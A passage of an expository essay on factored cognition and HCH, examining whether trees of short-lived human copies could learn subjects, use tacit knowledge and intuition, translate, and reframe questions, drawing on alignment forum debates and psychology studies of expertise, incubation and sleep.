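His evidence is partly introspective. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 mentally will probably think of other questions before reaching the answer, such as 10 times 17, then 2 times 17, and finally 170 plus 34. Similarly, someone who wants to give a friend a better Christmas present than a bottle of wine asks what the friend's hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. Harth suspects that all long thinking proceeds like this, and that becoming good at a subject largely means arranging it so that each piece hides most of its complexity from the others. For example,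 a person planning to go shopping thinks about how long it will take and what to bring home, and ignores thousands of details about how to walk, drive and pay.

If that is right, learning fits a tree better than it seems to. The lesson on steepness hides the calculations behind it in the same way. One commenter on Harth's work went further and counted even a relay with full notes as a way of dividing the problem, though probably an inefficient one.

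Yet Harth ended up pessimistic about HCH. When a reader asked whether a tree could solve exactly those questions whose subject a human could learn, he said no, because dividing the work adds overhead that a single learner avoids, and this overhead can be large. People often don't know how to divide a subject well until they have thought about it for a long time.

He names two disadvantages for H. The translation problem is that H receives a written answer that took a thousand hours of work, instead of having done that work herself. The alternating problem is that H can switch between asking questions and using the answers only a limited number of times, while D can do so millions of times.

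Harth gives a simple model of the second. He first considers whether each answer might bring H a fixed fraction of the way to the solution, and rejects this. On a beginner's exercise about complex numbers, one good question nearly finishes the job. On a famous open problem about prime numbers, asking for the best result so far hardly helps. He finds it more realistic that an answer is useful in proportion to what H already understands. If each answer adds a fraction c to her current understanding, then after n questions she has

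f(n) = (1 + c)ⁿ

times what she started with.

If reading and replying again take a total of three minutes and each question takes four, H can ask fourteen questions in her hour. If each answer increases her understanding by half, she finishes with 1.5¹⁴, or about 292, times the understanding she started with. D has no tree and has to work out her own answers. Harth imagines that D might get only a thousandth as much from each question because she spends a few seconds on it. If she asks one every ten seconds, D catches up with H after about 11,400 questions. That takes thirty-two hours, or four working days, and leaves her nearly a century to keep learning.

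Harth says the model is rough, and its long-run predictions are not credible. If D kept up this rate for a century of 2,000-hour years, her understanding would grow by a factor with more than 15,000 digits. Real people run out of good questions, forget things and get stuck. Still, the model gives a reason why a long life might matter even to someone who thinks slowly.

It also leaves out the relay. Suppose that H hands the problem on to another copy, and that a fraction r of her understanding survives the handover. Then each copy multiplies what it receives by (1 + c)ⁿ and passes on r times the result, so the line makes progress as long as

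r(1 + c)ⁿ > 1.

With fourteen questions that each add half, understanding still grows from one copy to the next if as little as one part in 292 survives. If each answer adds only 1 percent, fourteen questions multiply understanding by 1.15, and it shrinks from copy to copy unless at least 87 percent survives. Subjects that are slow to learn are therefore harder for short-lived copies. Calculus seems to be quick to learn for someone who needs a rule and slow for someone who needs to know which rule would be worth inventing. A longer limit helps in either case, because a copy that asks more questions can lose a larger share of its understanding when it stops and still pass on more than it started with.

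### People who have left the meeting

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, gave Harth a reason to expect that very little survives. He thinks of a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines that run in parallel and mostly do nothing. When a routine detects a situation it applies to, it interrupts. When a chess player looks at the board, one routine prompts the thought of protecting the queen, and another prompts the thought of moving a pawn. Imagining the position after the pawn moves sets off other routines.

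These interruptions let people use imperfect rules. A programmer may believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. This is false in several cases, but as soon as the programmer writes a file path, another routine interrupts with a reminder that the two systems handle paths differently. Other routines are triggered by code that draws windows and buttons or calls a system library, so the programmer doesn't have to remember a list of exceptions before starting.

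On this account, learning a subject changes the learner. Someone who has studied calculus for a year has acquired thousands of new routines, each triggered by something that may not come up for months. Byrnes compares this to a colleague who sits quietly through a meeting until somebody proposes an idea she tried last week, and then says it didn't work. In factored cognition, he says, each participant presents a report and leaves, so she can't speak up if she would have had something important to say an hour later.

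Strong HCH could show every new idea to 10,000 saved copies who have worked on the problem and ask each whether she has an objection. A copy who had already tried the idea would say so. A train of thought with a thousand steps would then take ten million consultations, which is a small number for a tree. This seems a complete answer to Byrnes's example of the colleague at the meeting.

Consulting saved copies is a weaker answer for the chess player. Each copy has only the skills she gained from one day of study, and consulting 10,000 of them doesn't produce anyone with the skills of 10,000 days of study. If spotting the danger in a position takes someone who has studied both openings and endgames for months, every saved copy may miss it and honestly report that she has no objection. The tree can compensate for copies leaving, but not for their lack of long experience with the subject.

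Harth replied that he had reached similar conclusions by a different path, and that Byrnes's account matched his own experience of thinking about hard problems, which felt like waiting for the right explanation to appear. He added that a problem for factored cognition might still be solvable. Byrnes agreed, and said that even its most enthusiastic advocates seemed unsure whether it would work.

### The saxophone and the notebook

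In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described a similar difficulty for language models. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel asks his readers to imagine instead that a pupil gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the pupil after him. Patel thinks no pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He argues that users have to teach language models like this because the models keep only text from one session to the next.

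The saxophone is about the hardest subject to pass on through notes, since much of what a player learns is in her lips and fingers. Calculus is much easier, because its definitions and proofs are already text. Patel's example from programming is closer to what a tree would do. When a session with Claude Code, a coding assistant, became too long, the program replaced it with a summary and continued. Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement that the two of them had worked hard to reach, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes would have prevented this mistake, but whoever writes them has to guess which reasons a successor will need, and that is hard to do for a whole subject.

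Others doubt that the problem is this serious. In a 2026 online discussion about how much text a model can hold at once, one commenter asked for an example of a software project that a much more capable future model couldn't complete in separate stretches of a million tokens. Someone also asked why ten or a hundred million tokens should be enough if one million wasn't. These questions are fair, because someone who says that a day is too short to learn mathematics should be able to say roughly how long would be enough, and why the work can be divided at that point but not earlier.

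A million tokens, though, is about 750,000 words, which would take Hugh fifty hours to read, or more than six working days. A copy in HCH with fifteen minutes can read a two-hundredth of that. If models turn out to learn whole subjects within very long contexts, this will be evidence that a worker can learn a lot in one long sitting without any change to its weights, but not that the sitting can be short.

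Success with notes would be better evidence, and the ARC-AGI-3 results provide some, if the developers' claims about models with files are right. But those models were already fluent in programming and logic, so the notes only had to supply new facts, such as the rules of a new game, which the models could understand at once. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who knows arithmetic has to learn to think in calculus from the notes, and has to start over every morning.

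Harth proposed a test that comes closer to this. Participants who don't know a textbook's subject try to solve a problem as hard as the hardest exercise in the book. Each has at most thirty minutes, but they may organise themselves as in strong HCH. He gave an 85 percent chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate anything equivalent, and said he would have given 50 to 60 percent before he began writing about factored cognition. The same test would be hard to run on current language models, because they have been trained on the textbooks. It would need a model whose training data left out the subject, or a subject nobody had written about when the model was trained.

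## Intuition and skills that people cannot put into words

Every copy starts with all the skills Hugh had when the system copied him. If he knew only arithmetic, each one-day copy would have to learn calculus from scratch, but it would already know how to talk and recognise faces. If he had translated French novels for thirty years, even a fifteen-minute copy would have his feel for French. Such a skill is called tacit knowledge, which means knowledge that a person can use but can't state.

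A tree can lack intuition for two reasons. Hugh may already have the intuition, but no copy ever sees a problem in the form it works on. A short life doesn't have to cause this, since a translator needs only seconds to get a feel for a sentence. The field may also be new to Hugh, in which case he starts with no intuition and no copy lives long enough to develop any. Fifteen minutes is too short to get a feel for a new language, for example.

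### Results that people can't explain

Shah once gave the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition. Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and give the answer at once. In Shah's retelling, when people asked how, Ramanujan said he had asked himself what the answer should be, saw that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), and then asked himself which one. This doesn't sound like work that a team could divide into pieces.

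Harth quotes this in *Intuition* and argues that intuition isn't a separate way of thinking. When you catch a ball, your brain works out where it will land without your noticing the calculation. When you see 8 × 5, the answer appears and you can't observe how. Yet nobody credits intuition for either. Suppose you feel sure that a mathematical conjecture is true, and two minutes later you find a short proof. At first you would have said you knew it by intuition, but afterwards you would point to the proof. Only your ability to explain how you reached the belief has changed. Harth concludes that "intuition" is just what people say when they can't explain a result afterwards.

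He calls the operations that a brain performs without showing its steps "primitives". Most people have one for catching a ball. A computer scientist may have one for working out that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to keep doubling. Ramanujan had primitives that most people couldn't replace with a month of work. In his account, all thinking consists of primitives, so splitting a question into smaller ones must eventually reach a step that a copy performs without splitting it further.

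Each copy keeps the skills that Hugh already has. A tree of Ramanujan's copies, for example, would have his primitives at every node, and they work in seconds. But a tree can't add much to them, because people acquire complicated primitives by seeing a huge number of cases, and Harth considers anything near the proverbial 10,000 hours of practice out of reach. Copies will form some small primitives whenever they learn anything, but he expects the tree to end with roughly the ones it started with.

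Harth's definition also implies that a copy that can prove a lemma can give the next copy a proof to check, while a copy that only feels the lemma is true can pass on nothing except its verdict. That verdict may still be useful. Before anyone copied him, Hugh could test himself on a thousand conjectures with known answers. If he was right about 800, every copy would know that the odds of a hunch being right were about four to one, even though nobody knew where the hunch came from. The odds would hold only for conjectures like the ones in the test.

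### A sentence in pieces

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI alignment, gave translation as an example of a skill that a tree would lose. A translator has learned her skill from many French sentences paired with their English versions. She can't look up the rules she uses, so the only way to get at her knowledge is to give her a sentence and see what she writes. If the tree cuts the sentence into pieces and gives each piece to a different copy, no copy receives the kind of input she learned to translate.

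How much she loses depends on how small the pieces are. If she translates 300 words an hour, a fifteen-minute copy can finish about seventy-five words, or a short paragraph. This is enough time for whole sentences, so the loss is in longer stretches of text. For example, French has two words for the English "you", *vous* for formal relationships and *tu* for close ones, so someone who translates an English novel into French has to decide when two characters switch from one to the other. A copy can leave a note for later copies that the switch comes in chapter 12, but she can't so easily explain why chapter 12 felt right, or how to keep an old man's jokes sounding slightly out of date.

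Christiano's limit on what a copy may read is much tighter. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders estimates that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs corresponds to about ten words of typical English, and a set of 10³⁰ to about thirty-eight. The same sets would allow only two to seven words if any word could follow any other, but most combinations never occur. A twenty-word sentence corresponds to about 10¹⁶ inputs, which is between the size Christiano thought was probably safe and the size he thought was probably unsafe. If copies have to stay close to the safe size, they have to split the sentence up.

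Christiano accepted that the translation would get worse. He said that after enough rounds of amplification the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary.

In 2018, Wei Dai asked how such a tree could match the best machine translator of the time, a neural network trained on pairs of sentences. The only method he could think of was for the copies to carry out the network's arithmetic by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring everything it knew about what words mean. Christiano thought the copies could instead work out what the French text meant and then express that meaning in English. To find the meaning of a phrase, a copy could ask whether it was an idiom, how its grammar combined the meanings of its parts, and where similar phrases occurred in a database.

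Wei Dai gave Christiano a test sentence about a class in which some of the undisciplined children "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". In Christiano's procedure, a copy goes through every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks other copies for the plausible meanings of both halves, then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. The copies that receive the halves follow the same procedure.

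The full sentence has twenty words, so there are nineteen places to cut it. If T(n) is the number of copies needed to find the meaning of a phrase of n words, leaving out those who fit the halves together, then T(1) = 1 and

T(n) = 1 + 2(T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n − 1)) = 3ⁿ⁻¹.

A twenty-word sentence takes about 1.16 billion copies. Nearly all of them repeat work done elsewhere, because the sentence contains only 210 different phrases. If the copies shared a memory, they could work out each phrase once, so the amount of work isn't a serious problem.

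A subtler meaning was harder for the tree to find. The sentence may mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless or, as Christiano understood the alternative, that the undisciplined children generally tended to be restless. He said the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the second meaning, and he wasn't sure it could without searching a very large database for similar uses. A fluent reader takes a few seconds to read the sentence, whether she notices both meanings or misses one.

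Wei Dai's main reply was that this method replaces an easy skill with a harder one. Machines could already learn to translate from examples, but nobody had taught one enough linguistics to rebuild translation from theory. If the copies' linguistics lacked a concept, they would all make the same mistake, so running the question again with different copies wouldn't help. For example, they might not have been told about implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating, as when "some of the children" suggests "not all of them".

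He also asked how the tree would learn from a customer who sent back a bad translation. When a neural network makes a mistake, its training procedure calculates how much each weight contributed and adjusts them all. A programmer debugging translation software can look at what each part produced and use her own sense of the language to find the part that went wrong. The copies can't do this, because they never see enough of the text to use their sense of the language. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected answer and tracing the error down the tree one question at a time. Christiano preferred to add the bad translation to a store of past cases that later copies would consult. That would stop the tree from repeating exactly the same mistake, but it would help with a new sentence only if a copy recognised that the old case was relevant.

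### What is left for the copies to do

Translation is a fairly specialised skill, and a tree could do a lot of useful work without it. Wei Dai's larger worry was that understanding a request and dividing it into smaller tasks also depend on tacit knowledge.

Suppose the business owner asks whether clause 14 of his contract is normal. He wants to know whether he should worry about signing, not how many contracts contain a similar clause. Someone who had heard the whole conversation would understand this easily, from a general knowledge of people and a rough idea of what he is like. A copy that sees only the question and the clause may take the question literally. Wei Dai pointed out that someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the copy wouldn't know to ask what he meant.

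The same applies to the choice of lemmas A, B and C. Hugh may be good at splitting a conjecture without being able to say how he does it. If he splits it himself, the tree benefits from this skill. But under meta-execution, a group of copies chooses the lemmas and each sees only a fragment of the question, so no copy sees enough of the conjecture to use the skill.

Christiano proposed breaking the tasks down anyway and recovering the lost abilities from sources outside the copies. The copies don't need to know French if they know how to learn it. They can study sentences with their translations, put questions to human translators, and record what they find in a memory that later copies use. In principle, this memory can hold as much as a neural network would have learned from the same material. The plan works only if the abilities the copies still have after the tasks are broken down are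 enough to acquire the rest. Christiano treated whether they are enough as the key question.

Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because he didn't see what the copies add if they contribute little except the ability to follow literal instructions. One could instead train a network directly on the sentences.

Christiano gave two reasons to keep them. The more important one, he thought, was that people might find a procedure that gives good answers but is far too slow to run, and amplification with distillation could turn it into a fast one. The other was that a person who reads only a few words can still do much more than a hand-written program. Saunders gave the example of a copy that lists the possible meanings of a word, which it can do even if nobody has compiled a dictionary. Wei Dai objected that dictionaries already exist. Christiano replied that one could do the same for grammatical phrases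 of up to ten words.

No dictionary covers phrases of that length, but a good translator has a feel for a great many of them. So the copies keep whatever part of Hugh's skill works on pieces as small as the ones they receive. If the pieces are single words, that part is little more than a dictionary. If they are ten words long, it includes most idioms, and if they are whole paragraphs, it includes nearly everything a translator does in an ordinary day.

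Wei Dai also argued that learning from outside experts runs into the original problem. Copies that take in an expert's knowledge in large pieces may take in something harmful with it, but if the pieces are small, they miss what only the whole can convey. This seems right if the pieces are kept small for security. The argument is much weaker if the only reason for the limit is that short examples make better training data, because a fifteen-minute copy can then show an outside translator a whole page.

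### How experts acquire intuition

A field new to Hugh is a harder problem, because he has no skill in it to preserve. The classic evidence on how people develop a feel for a subject comes from chess. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about twenty-five pieces on the board, and then tried to set it up from memory. After one look, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others.

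So the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon also timed the players as they put down the pieces. The players placed them in quick groups separated by pauses, and the pieces in a group were usually related in the game, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. The master's groups tended to be larger. He seems to have learned to see familiar arrangements as single units, much as a reader sees words rather than letters.

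The study had only three players, and later research with many more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. Remembering a position also differs from knowing what to play. But the main finding has held up well, and it suggests why experts often can't explain their choices. A master knows tens of thousands of patterns, by Simon's estimates, and never learned most of them as rules.

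Chase and Simon guessed that a master had spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. The lower figure is 1,250 eight-hour days. One-day copies can't pool this practice, just as they can't pool practice in calculus. They can share only the patterns they can describe.

Long practice doesn't always produce good intuition. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a review of earlier research. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet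 these conditions fairly well, but stock picking and long-term political forecasting don't. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

In one of their examples, experienced nurses caring for premature babies could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and drew out a list of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. So an expert who can't explain a skill may still be able to pass on part of it if someone asks about enough cases.

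A tree can give unusually fast feedback. Suppose Hugh wants to develop a feel for which lemmas in a new field are true. He writes down his guess about a lemma and sends the lemma to a copy. His clock stops while he waits, so for him the answer arrives at once, whereas a mathematician outside the tree may have to wait months. But Hugh still has to read each lemma and think about it. At thirty seconds per lemma, he gets through 30 in fifteen minutes and 960 in an eight-hour day, compared with 1.2 million in 10,000 hours of practice. A day of guessing and checking wouldn't make anyone a master, but it might be enough to learn a few useful distinctions.

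### Tables, statistics and search

The tree may not need intuition if it can get the same results another way. A chess master who sees at a glance that White is winning has learned to do this from thousands of games. Copies with the records of those games could look for similar positions and count how often White won. If a table held 50,000 patterns and comparing each one with the position took a minute, comparing them all would take about 833 hours of work, which is very little for a tree.

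A tree could play Go without pattern recognition. As Zhu says in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, it can try every move, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game. No copy has to judge a position by eye, because the copies at the bottom only have to score finished games. Nobody could run this search, though, because with about 250 legal moves per turn and games of 150 turns, there are around 10³⁶⁰ lines of play.

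Zhu adds that applying amplification and distillation to Go would resemble the training of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero has a neural network that evaluates positions quickly. A limited search uses these evaluations to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and training then adjusts the network to match the search. After many rounds, the network can quickly identify good positions without a search.

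This suggests how the whole procedure could acquire intuition even though no copy lives long enough to. In the literal tree, every copy starts with the skills Hugh had at the beginning, but in training, the copies in each round start with whatever the last round's model learned. The skill a human player builds over 10,000 hours would be stored in the model's weights rather than in anybody's notes. This training works in Go because a search that looks further ahead usually finds better moves, and because the rules settle who won. In a field where a group of copies can't reach better judgments than a single copy makes at a glance, the next model has nothing to learn.

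Image recognition is harder to replace, since a person can't say how she recognises a cat. Saunders quotes Christiano on an informal game, which Christiano had played three times, where two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One debater says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this by saying that two lines meeting at sixty degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that copies could therefore classify the picture by working through the same claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to cat.

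Three rounds of a game are not much evidence. The debaters could also see the whole picture, so they could see that the ears were worth mentioning. Copies who start from pixels have to find the ears first. At the safe end of Christiano's limit, a copy can see about six pixels in sixteen shades of grey, so a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels becomes about 6,700 pieces, none of which looks like part of an animal. The tree can try every pair of lines in the picture, but somebody still has to supply the rule that pointy ears indicate a cat, and a way to tell a cat from a fox.

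The history of computer vision suggests that people are not very good at writing such rules. For decades, researchers designed features for programs to look for. In 2012 a neural network that learned its own features won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and designed features soon fell out of use. Machine translation made a similar shift. In both fields, researchers succeeded by letting programs learn instead of trying harder to state what people see. They had far less labour available than a tree does, so this doesn't prove that explicit rules can't work.

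For translation, Zhu reports that Christiano expected the copies to rely at some point on "brute statistical regularity". A copy would use the fact that one phrase usually corresponds to another without being able to say why. A simple table of such correspondences would miss many phrases. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word sequences, and a library of a billion words contains at most a thousandth of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are things someone might say. A translator can handle a phrase she has never seen because it resembles others in ways she has learned to notice, and a table that records only exact phrases can't do this.

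Copies do allow one way of studying Hugh's tacit knowledge that wasn't available to the nurses' interviewers. All copies start in the same state, so the tree can show one copy a sentence and another copy the same sentence with one word changed. Any difference between their translations must come from that word. Thousands of these comparisons would show what Hugh's feel for French responds to, even though he couldn't have said so himself. The copies have to see whole sentences for this, which the tightest limits forbid, but Hugh could do the tests before the tree starts. Saunders stressed that nothing limits how long the person may prepare.

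In a new field, there is no skilled Hugh to test, so the copies have to find the regularities themselves. Sometimes this takes blind trial and error. Christiano gave the example of a random electronic circuit of twenty gates sealed in a box. Even a clever person who can only try inputs and watch the outputs eventually has to guess at the circuit and check. A tree can make vastly more guesses than a person can, so the short life of each copy is only a slight disadvantage here.

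A commenter on Saunders's essay argued that when people judge explicit reasoning to be better than their own hunches, they are usually right. The commenter thought the case for HCH would have a major flaw if tacit knowledge gave clearly better results than any amount of explicit reasoning could. Wei Dai replied that short time limits may force the copies to reason explicitly even when nobody thinks it is better.

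Kahneman and Klein's conditions help show when a tree would suffer from lacking intuition. When cues are weak and feedback is poor, the tree loses little, because experts' intuitions are often unreliable and simple statistical formulas have frequently matched or beaten them. When cues are regular and feedback is quick, intuition is worth having, but there are usually also many recorded cases to build tables from or train a model on. The mathematician's feel for which lemmas are true belongs mostly to this second group, because proofs and counterexamples keep correcting it. But she may sense only a few times in her career, as she does in the second year, that she has been trying to prove the wrong statement. That is too few cases for a table, and perhaps too few for her to know how far to trust the feeling.

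## Noticing that the question should be asked differently

The mathematician's decision in her second year is an example of reframing, replacing a question with a better one instead of answering it as posed. Knowledge and intuition don't guarantee reframing, because a tree can have plenty of both and use them on the wrong question. A copy's job is to answer the question it receives, so if Hugh asks for a proof of lemma A, the copy will try to prove lemma A, whether or not anyone needs it.

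A person who works on a whole problem for months keeps seeing small signs that the question should be asked differently. In a tree, those signs may be spread across different copies, none of whom has seen the original question.

### Twelve correct lemmas

Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. He tries a few values and gets 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime. He decides to show that no value is divisible by a smaller prime. With a day to work, he has time to ask one copy whether 2 ever divides a value, another whether 3 does, and so on through the twelve primes below 41. He asks a thirteenth copy to check the first forty values.

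All thirteen answers are correct. None of the twelve primes divides any value, and the first forty values are all prime. Hugh thinks he is making good progress and plans to continue with larger primes. But the conjecture is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

The copy that dealt with 3 was close to seeing this. Its proof relies on the formula leaving the same remainder when divided by 3 at n = 0, n = 3, n = 6 and so on. Remainders repeat in the same way for any other divisor. Since 41 divides the value at n = 0, it must also divide the value at n = 41, which is 1,763, or 41 × 43. But Hugh had asked this copy only about 3. It had never seen the conjecture, so it had no reason to try 41.

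The problem is harder when no single copy has all the evidence. The copy working on lemma A may find that the lemma needs an extra assumption, while the copy working on lemma B finds that its lemma needs the same assumption in a different form. Each copy would report a small technical repair, whereas someone who had worked on both lemmas would begin to suspect that the conjecture itself needs the assumption.

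Hugh could have caught his mistake by asking one copy to look for a counterexample. It is harder to arrive at the better question of why the formula gives a prime forty times in a row. The answer comes from a number system that includes the square root of −163, and checking possible divisors one at a time is unlikely to lead anyone to it.

### Whether anyone else can choose the question

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that delegation can't remove this problem. In the comments on his published research plan, he compared HCH to a bureaucracy. He thinks bureaucracies fail even when their members mean well, because there are few good ways to divide a problem and people find it hard to discover new ones. Government intelligence agencies resemble HCH in that they exist to help someone at the top make decisions, but in his experience such organisations work no better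 than others.

Choosing the first question is especially hard. If Hugh's instructions don't convey what he wants, the copies below can't correct them, because only Hugh can say what he meant. Wentworth added that anything written in English is already an imperfect version of what the writer has in mind. A researcher who wants a formal definition of "knowledge", for example, may get one that fits the word but not her purpose. Wentworth also said that software teams often solve the wrong problem even after the boss has explained the whole problem, undivided.

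Hugh might begin by asking his copies which questions he should ask. Wentworth objected that these copies would also need to know what to ask, and so would the copies below them. He asked where this ends, and why the last copy's list would include everything crucial. He also thought that watching the tree work wouldn't help, since Hugh can't notice that the tree has missed something unless he already knows what to look for.

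One commenter replied that most of this shows HCH to be inefficient rather than incapable. More than 99 percent of a tree's effort can go to checking. Instead of splitting the question himself, Hugh can pass it unchanged to something like a scientific community, where many teams try different approaches and others criticise and summarise their work. The commenter wasn't troubled that nobody can list in advance everything Hugh has to remember, because a complete list would leave little need for a person in the system.

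Wentworth insisted that the problem was capability. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't identify someone who can. So even if one of Hugh's teams finds the right question, he might still choose another team's.

This is a serious problem when Hugh wouldn't recognise the better question if he saw it, but sometimes he would. One line of arithmetic is enough to show him that n² + n + 41 isn't always prime, even if he didn't suspect it beforehand. No such line exists to test a definition of knowledge. Copies also have an advantage over software teams because, in strong HCH, the system can save Hugh after he has read and thought about the question, and duplicates of him will understand it exactly as he does.

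But the commenter's confidence depended on a generous time limit. He imagined a hand-picked team with "a couple of weeks" and access to their own HCH. Ten working days is 320 times as long as fifteen minutes, so a tree of fifteen-minute copies might still fail even if he was right about that team. He was also less sure about trained systems, which couldn't support such elaborate structures.

### What second thoughts cost

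A fifteen-minute copy has time for only three questions, at four minutes each. If Hugh uses one to ask for a different approach, or for an attempt to refute the claim, he has only two left for his original plan. The same request would take less than 1 percent of an eight-hour day. A second opinion therefore uses a much larger share of a copy's time when the limit is short.

Copies can also report that a question seems badly posed. A fifty-word warning takes only twelve seconds to read, but getting it to the top is hard. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, eight copies stand between the bottom level and Hugh. If each passes on a warning nine times out of ten, it reaches him 43 percent of the time. If they pass on every warning, and one copy in a thousand has a doubt, the tree produces more than a million warnings. Somebody has to decide which ones matter, and that is difficult without knowing the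 original question.

The commenter suggested giving each copy pointers to the questions above its own. The copy that dealt with 3 could then have looked up the conjecture, and might have thought of trying 41. But a copy at the bottom of the ten-level tree has nine questions above it. At a hundred words each, they take 3.6 minutes to read, nearly a quarter of its time.

Hugh can also start again. The first Hugh returns a report instead of an answer. He might write that the formula fails at n = 40 and that somebody should ask why it works for so long. A new Hugh receives the original question and asks for this report before doing anything else. Five restarts multiply the total labour by only six, and a 500-word report takes two minutes to read. The new Hugh loses whatever the old one didn't write down. More importantly, a restart corrects the question only if the first Hugh noticed that something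 was wrong, because otherwise he recommends checking more primes.

### A good question that nobody asks

Harth distinguishes the claim that a good way to split a problem exists from the claim that the tree will find it, since the two are easy to confuse. He compares HCH with debate, another proposal for getting reliable answers from AI systems. Debate works like Christiano's game with the hidden picture, in which the claims get simpler until the judge can check one. In Harth's idealised version of debate, the debaters can search every possible explanation, so a good one only has to exist, whereas the copies in HCH have to think of it themselves.

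His example is the proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is easy once someone asks whether, given any finite list of primes, you can construct one that isn't on it. If you multiply the primes on the list together and add 1, none of them divides the result, so its prime factors must be new. A professor who knows the proof can present it this way, but the question may never occur to a student who hasn't seen it.

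Harth also gives a toy model in which a true statement has many possible explanations, but only one that a person can check. Someone who tries a hundred at random from a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A tree can do much better by dividing the million among 10,000 copies. Harth accepted that HCH can explore fruitless directions first, but he doubted that it would find good enough ways to split up problems to become superintelligent. Shah wasn't convinced, because amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. If each copy asks two questions, this takes only a hundred levels. Shah didn't expect reasoning on this scale to look anything like one person's, and he thought brute force would be much more feasible.

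Exhaustive search might even work for finding questions. Saunders estimates that there are about 10³⁰ pieces of typical English up to thirty-eight words long, so the tree could consider every plausible question of that length. The right one is probably among them, if existing words can express it, but some copy still has to pick it out. In a knockout tournament, the best question has to win about a hundred comparisons. If the judges choose correctly 99 percent of the time, it has a 37 percent chance of winning the tournament. If they choose correctly 90 percent of the time, its chance is about 1 in 38,000.

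The judges are copies of Hugh with fifteen minutes each, and the best question may concern a subject they haven't learned. Repeating a comparison helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Brute force can therefore make up for Hugh not thinking of a question, but it doesn't help much if he can't recognise a good one, which was Wentworth's objection.

### Leaving a problem alone

People often see a problem differently after setting it aside for a while. Psychologists call this incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined earlier experiments and found that breaks help. According to *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016), that analysis covered 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, so an average person who takes a break does better than about 61 percent of those who don't. *Exploration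 of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a somewhat larger benefit, 0.39 standard deviations, across 52 studies of creative tasks.

Breaks helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as listing uses for a brick, than with insight problems, which people solve by seeing the problem in a new way. Reframing a question is more like solving an insight problem, so the average benefit probably overstates how much a break helps with reframing.

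Gilhooly discusses three explanations. The first is that people secretly keep working on the problem during the break. He rejects it because people did the task that filled the break just as well as others who did only that task.

The second explanation is that people let go of a wrong approach. In one experiment that Gilhooly describes, people who had seen misleading hints were more likely to solve a problem once they had forgotten the hints. In another, people stuck on a geometry puzzle benefited as much from a four-minute break as from a twelve-minute one, so turning their attention elsewhere may have been enough. A large online experiment with anagrams and word puzzles found that breaks helped only when people received misleading clues.

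Gilhooly prefers the third explanation, that the brain keeps working on the problem unconsciously. His main evidence is that a break can help even if it comes right after the instructions, before anyone has had time to get stuck on a wrong approach. But much of this evidence comes from tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for objects. Experiments on whether an unrelated task helps people make better choices have had mixed results, as *On making the right choice* notes.

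### Sleeping on it

*Sleep inspires insight* (Wagner, Gais and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on sleep and insight. Sixty-six people practised turning strings of digits into a final answer, one step at a time. They weren't told that the second step always gave the final answer. One group spent the next eight hours asleep, while the other two stayed awake, one by day and one by night. When they returned to the task, thirteen of the twenty-two who had slept found the shortcut (59 percent), compared with five of the twenty-two in each waking group (23 percent).

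Later results have been weaker. In *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection*, which used the same task, four people (18 percent) found the rule after a silent night's sleep and nobody did after staying awake, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) report in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* that Wagner and colleagues didn't reproduce their own high success rate in another study, and that a different group found that sleep helped younger people but not older ones.

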